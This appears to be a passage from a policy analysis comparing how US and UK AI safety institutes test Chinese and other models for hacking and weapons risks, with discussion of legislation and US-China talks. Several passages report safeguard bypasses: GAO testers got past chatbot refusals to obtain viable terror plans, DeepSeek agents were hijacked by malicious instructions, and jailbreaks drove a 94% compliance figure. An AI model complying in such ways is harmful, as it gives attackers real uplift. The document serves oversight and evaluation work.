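Where UK AISI's public charts leave models unnamed, it can still give the names to ministers and developers privately, so officials may know more than the charts show. Anonymity mostly disadvantages the public and governments without such access. An evaluator can name models without taking an adversary-centered approach, as UK AISI already does in much of its work on hacking.

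### Which questions each framing can answer

| Question | Adversary-centered testing | Actor-neutral testing |
|---|---|---|
| How much would a novice gain? | Only if novices are tested as well | Yes, with a suitable human uplift study |
| How much would a rival's weapons programme gain? | Yes in principle, if testers can simulate the programme; no public example | Partly, through trials with experts |
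| How soon will a rival state have a capability of its own? | Yes, if testers measure the lag on relevant tasks | Only if the results can be sorted by country |
| Could criminals misuse an open-weight model? | Yes, but only for the models it selects | Yes, whatever the model's origin |
| Does a model contain a backdoor? | Sometimes; knowledge of the developer can guide the search | Sometimes, if testers look for hidden behaviour |
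| Which model needs action? | Yes, if the institute names it | Yes, if the institute names it |
| How many people will try, and would a state use its weapon? | Not from testing models | Not from testing models |

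## What do governments do with the results, and does the framing affect cooperation?

American politicians have used CAISI's results on Chinese models mostly in arguments about what Americans should buy and how far behind China is. They have rarely used the results in decisions about chemical or biological weapons, which CAISI's published tests barely cover. UK AISI and the International Network direct their findings more towards developers, defenders and other testers, but what those groups did in response is harder to trace.

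### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, published a report on American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they examined where the models come from, how developers train them, and whether American developers offer a good enough alternative.

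Four of the report's five findings are about how widely Americans use the models, why companies choose them, how much their developers copied from American models, and Beijing's wish to make other countries depend on them. The fifth is that the risks are growing in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. None of the findings' titles mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In the foreword, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published with the report, the chairmen write mainly about hacking when they discuss dangerous capabilities.

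Their most alarming evidence came from an American AI company they did not name. In September, the company reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The company may well be right, but it competes with Zhipu. A public testing body could have checked the claim, but CAISI seems to have stopped publishing assessments of individual models by then.

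The chairmen also wrote that NIST had identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They may have meant GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed in July. If so, the claim was out of date, because later that month CAISI and UK AISI found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking.

They concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as hacking. In their own example, though, Zhipu was five months behind, a gap only one month smaller. More importantly, American models had become dangerous enough that even a model five months behind them caused alarm.

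The chairmen's third example was a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are better evidence of real misuse than any benchmark score, but they don't show that the Chinese government was involved.

### Bans, and an American alternative

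Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including that the government systematically evaluate Chinese models. Others would create a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

The chairmen also want to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, a Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of civilian agencies' systems, and the chairmen want to extend such restrictions to other Chinese developers.

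These bans would protect American offices from backdoors and hijacked agents. They would not stop someone like the attacker in South Korea, who could still download the model, or a terrorist who wanted help with a toxin. The chairmen's recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences are more relevant to those cases.

They also proposed a national programme to develop American open-weight models. It would give developers public computing power, shared facilities for evaluation, lawful access to leading American models for training, and the government as a customer. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) explains why they think it is necessary. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

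If the programme worked, it would reduce American companies' dependence on China but could increase the risk of misuse. Anyone, including a Chinese weapons scientist, could download a near-frontier American model. Defenders would also have less time to prepare, because the open models would be closer to the best closed ones. The shared evaluation facilities could test for weapons risks before release, but only if someone gave them that task and developers agreed to wait for the results.

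Uren supports the programme but calls the report's discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy". He argues that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect, so companies should check for them wherever a model was made. DoorDash, one of the companies the chairmen examined, already treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Uren is right about the precautions a company should take, but they may not catch a deliberate backdoor. Knowing who built the model helps with that risk.

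### A risk assessment within 72 hours

Five months before the House report, Daniel Remler of CNAS made a more precise proposal in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026). He wanted the Department of Commerce to publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. He complained that Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by then, all weeks or months late.

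A late warning is much less useful for an open-weight model, since attackers can download the model on the day it is released. But 72 hours is very little time for an assessment. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days later. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took a week and covered only hacking.

In three days, testers could run automated question sets, try known jailbreaks and score some hacking tasks, but they could not recruit novices, set them a laboratory task and compare the results. A strict deadline would therefore favour tests that a computer can grade, and the first official judgement of a model would provide little evidence of how much it helps someone make a weapon. Commerce could avoid this by labelling the first assessment preliminary and publishing the results of slower tests later.

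Remler also proposed that the Department of Energy set up a classified programme of adversarial testing for Chinese systems. That might suit weapons tests better, because the department's staff could use secret information about what a foreign weapons programme lacks. The public would probably see none of the results.

In September, the Chinese website Huxiu published a translation of much of Remler's assessment as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The translation includes his evidence on biology, which is more specific than anything CAISI has published about DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. Remler also found that the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons had left out Chinese models. For example, a February 2026 evaluation of AI agents covered only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

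CAISI is well placed to fill this gap. Remler's evidence is a good reason to test newer Chinese models for weapons risks, but it doesn't prove that they provide substantial help, because R1 came out in January 2025 and a test score doesn't measure uplift.

### Thresholds instead of rankings

Remler's best argument is against measuring China's AI mainly by how far it trails that of the U.S. "Policy built on relative rankings breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows", he writes, and defeatism when the lead shrinks. He wants testers to find out what Chinese systems can do and whether they have crossed particular danger thresholds, which the size of the gap does not show.

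The same thresholds would work for a model from any country, though. Remler accepts that some risks come from any capable system without adequate safeguards, but he argues that the most significant ones come from the Chinese political system. Chinese law compels companies to assist the intelligence services, for instance, and China's armed forces are already buying AI from private suppliers.

That is a good argument for studying how the Chinese state uses AI, but it is weaker when the concern is weapons misuse by other people. Remler calls this danger "proxy empowerment" and attributes it to open weights and weak safeguards, and a developer in any country could release a model with both.

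He also repeated CAISI's finding that agents running on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. By June 2026 that figure was at least eight months old, and the model tested was more than a year old. The following month, CAISI found GLM-5.2 much harder to hijack.

In August, CNAS (2026) summarised an article that drew on five CAISI reports. According to the summary, CAISI asked one DeepSeek model to help with online scams and hacking, and the model complied every time. The summary does not mention jailbreaks, which CAISI used to obtain its headline compliance figure of 94%. Both uses of CAISI's work repeat the striking number but omit some of the conditions that explain it.

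### Does the law require these tests?

CAISI's duties to test Chinese models come from the executive branch, through Lutnick and the Action Plan. A later administration could remove these duties as easily as this one added them, unless Congress puts them into law.

Some legislation on Chinese AI instead addresses the copying of American models. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Moolenaar co-sponsors. The bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that use improper methods to copy American models through distillation, and to consider sanctions against them.

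The bill concerns theft, but it is somewhat relevant to weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worry that copied models are less safe than the originals. A developer that copied a model's scientific skill without its refusals would give criminals a better tool. Sanctions might discourage copying, but someone would still have to test a copy to find out how dangerous it was.

### Warnings that don't depend on a rival

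The clearest public warning to defenders involving UK AISI is the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published a few days before the weights were due for release. Companies with weakly defended networks could use the result regardless of where the model came from, but publication alone doesn't show that anyone strengthened a network because of it.

UK AISI aims its safeguards work at developers. It measured a large difference between two leading systems, which suggests that some developers now have much stronger defences. But it named neither system, so outsiders cannot tell whether its advice contributed.

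The Network's work on shared methods has a better-documented result. Its first joint exercise led three institutes to fix differences in their code and get closer scores. This helped the testers themselves and did not require them to agree on who might misuse a model.

The United States also produces such findings outside CAISI. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, secretly tested how useful four American chatbots would be to terrorists. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that two suggested attacks with explosives and two suggested attacks on the electrical grid. Each produced its plan in under 12 hours. Experts judged that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would do damage.

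All four chatbots refused some requests, removed information or suspended the tester's account, but the testers bypassed these defences. GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which model produced which plan.

The test is good evidence that the safeguards on ordinary commercial products can fail. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because GAO did not report what a similar person could have planned with a search engine. Each of the four models also faced only one scenario, so readers cannot use the results to rank them.

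Senator Maggie Hassan requested the work and used it to call on Congress to act. She is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. Her argument doesn't depend on a foreign rival, since the models were American and the attacker could have been anyone.

### Does comparing countries damage the testers' credibility?

Some critics think CAISI's comparisons with China make it an advocate for American companies. Hartford called the DeepSeek assessment a political hit piece, and The Decoder suspected that CAISI had its own political agenda. Their suspicion is harder to dismiss because American politicians have not kept testing and promotion separate.

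Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired a House hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025, said it was crucial to understand the Chinese models' capabilities and vulnerabilities "in order to encourage the adoption of American models" (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). A tester who accepts that purpose has a reason to look for flaws mainly in Chinese models. Lutnick's praise for American AI when CAISI released its DeepSeek findings likewise made the measurements look like an advertisement.

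A test's purpose doesn't determine its result, however. CAISI also published findings that didn't help American sales, such as the low cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Possible bias is a bigger problem with CAISI's private biology questions, because readers have to trust CAISI.

Chinese readers have already seen a similar dismissal. The editors who introduced Huxiu's translation of *Red Lines* called Remler's work a product of confrontational thinking and asked readers to treat it critically. They argued that its "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American government to suppress China. They still published the virology scores, so readers could see the evidence too. They were also attacking a private research institute, not CAISI.

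Supporters of adversary-centered testing reply that this approach gave the American institute political support when the institute needed it. In May 2025, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Lutnick to broaden the institute's work to include China's AI progress. According to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute to Counter China's Growing AI Threat*, they praised the institute's technical expertise and wanted to discuss what resources it needed. Less than a week after that article, Lutnick announced CAISI and gave it much the same task.

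The letter shows that the China work had support from both parties, but not that the institute would have closed without it or that Lutnick acted because of the letter. Even with that support, CAISI's budget was well below UK AISI's. Britain funded a larger institute without asking it to measure a rival country's AI, though British politics is different enough that the comparison proves little.

The supporters have a stronger case when they say that Chinese models need outside scrutiny. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* also reports SemiAnalysis's conclusion that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering dangers from hacking, biology and loss of control. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, although the leading ones have published safety reports for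 some major models.

Commercial pressure is another reason for governments to test. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will ignore security and safety to save money. If he is right, warnings that rely on customers to run their own tests will often fail.

Testing is scarce across open-weight models, not only in China's closed laboratories or for models that Americans consider hostile. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one had gone through all four kinds of evaluation the review looked for, and most had gone through none. The paper recommends matching the evaluation to the particular risks of open weights. An institute that adopted this rule could still spend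 most of its time on Chinese models, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but people in other countries could accept its reason more easily.

### Talks with China

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. The announcement alone does not show that they will discuss weapons misuse or exchange test results.

An incident channel is best suited to events that both governments can recognise, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign company. It is less suited to weapons findings. If CAISI discovered that a Chinese open-weight model gives novices reliable advice about a toxin, no attack would have taken place, and the developer could not recall downloaded copies. The two governments would have to decide in advance whether such a discovery counts as an incident.

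Much of the recent debate has been about the behaviour of AI agents, not terrorists. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that China's newest AI safety framework, from September, warns that AI's self-accelerating development could exceed human control. The column appeared in October, after the dialogue was announced, and still called for direct channels for companies and researchers in the two countries to share safety information, which a line between governments would not necessarily provide.

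There is some basis for talks about weapons. Earlier versions of China's framework warned about non-experts and terrorists. AI Safety in China describes a Chinese white paper that warned of the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals. It also reports that an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, proposed cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency responses under the United Nations.

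China also has people who could take part. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI institutes, to a small group of scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Some prominent Chinese AI researchers later joined international meetings, including the one at Bletchley Park.

Remler distrusts this sort of cooperation. He calls its advocates "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power, and he thinks Beijing favours the United Nations because it can build coalitions there. Even if he is right about the motive, the two governments could share a narrow interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to make toxins, which could kill people in either country. A warning about a model that helps make a toxin would reveal little about either government's weapons.

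The warning still could not disclose the test questions. One government could name the model, the general type of task and the skill level of the users it helped, then let the other run its own tests. Actor-neutral wording would probably make this easier, because an official in Beijing could act on a finding about novices without accepting that China is an adversary. This is conjecture, because it has not been tested in any public exchange of this kind.

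### Did the framing change who cooperates?

The Network excluded China in 2024, and the American institute was missing from the joint exercise published in February 2025. CAISI's duties on adversaries cannot explain either event, because Lutnick did not assign them until four months after that exercise was published. The institute was missing again in July 2025. The new duties might have played a part then, but the published exercise gives no evidence that they did.

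The adversary-centered mandate also did not prevent CAISI and UK AISI from testing Kimi K3 together. The reported White House request that American companies delay British access to new models threatened cooperation, but that dispute was about whether an ally could see American models before a US review finished, not about how the institutes described China.

Chinese reactions are weak evidence too. The Korea Times column says Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back. Those calls came largely from people in American AI companies, and rejecting them is not the same as rejecting a CAISI test. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese developer refusing to fix a weakness because CAISI had reported it. CAISI's criticism of DeepSeek may have had the opposite effect and helped persuade Z.ai to make GLM-5.2 harder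 to hijack, or Z.ai may have done so for ordinary commercial reasons.

Competition might even help negotiations. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that a longer American lead would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in international talks. They also propose diplomacy and technology that lets distrustful governments verify an agreement.

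A comment by Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, complicates their argument. According to the Korea Times column, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies debate, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them. If other Chinese leaders agree, a longer American lead could increase Washington's leverage while giving Beijing less reason to discuss safety. A test showing what a Chinese model already lets a novice do would address Xu's doubt better than another estimate of how many months China is behind.
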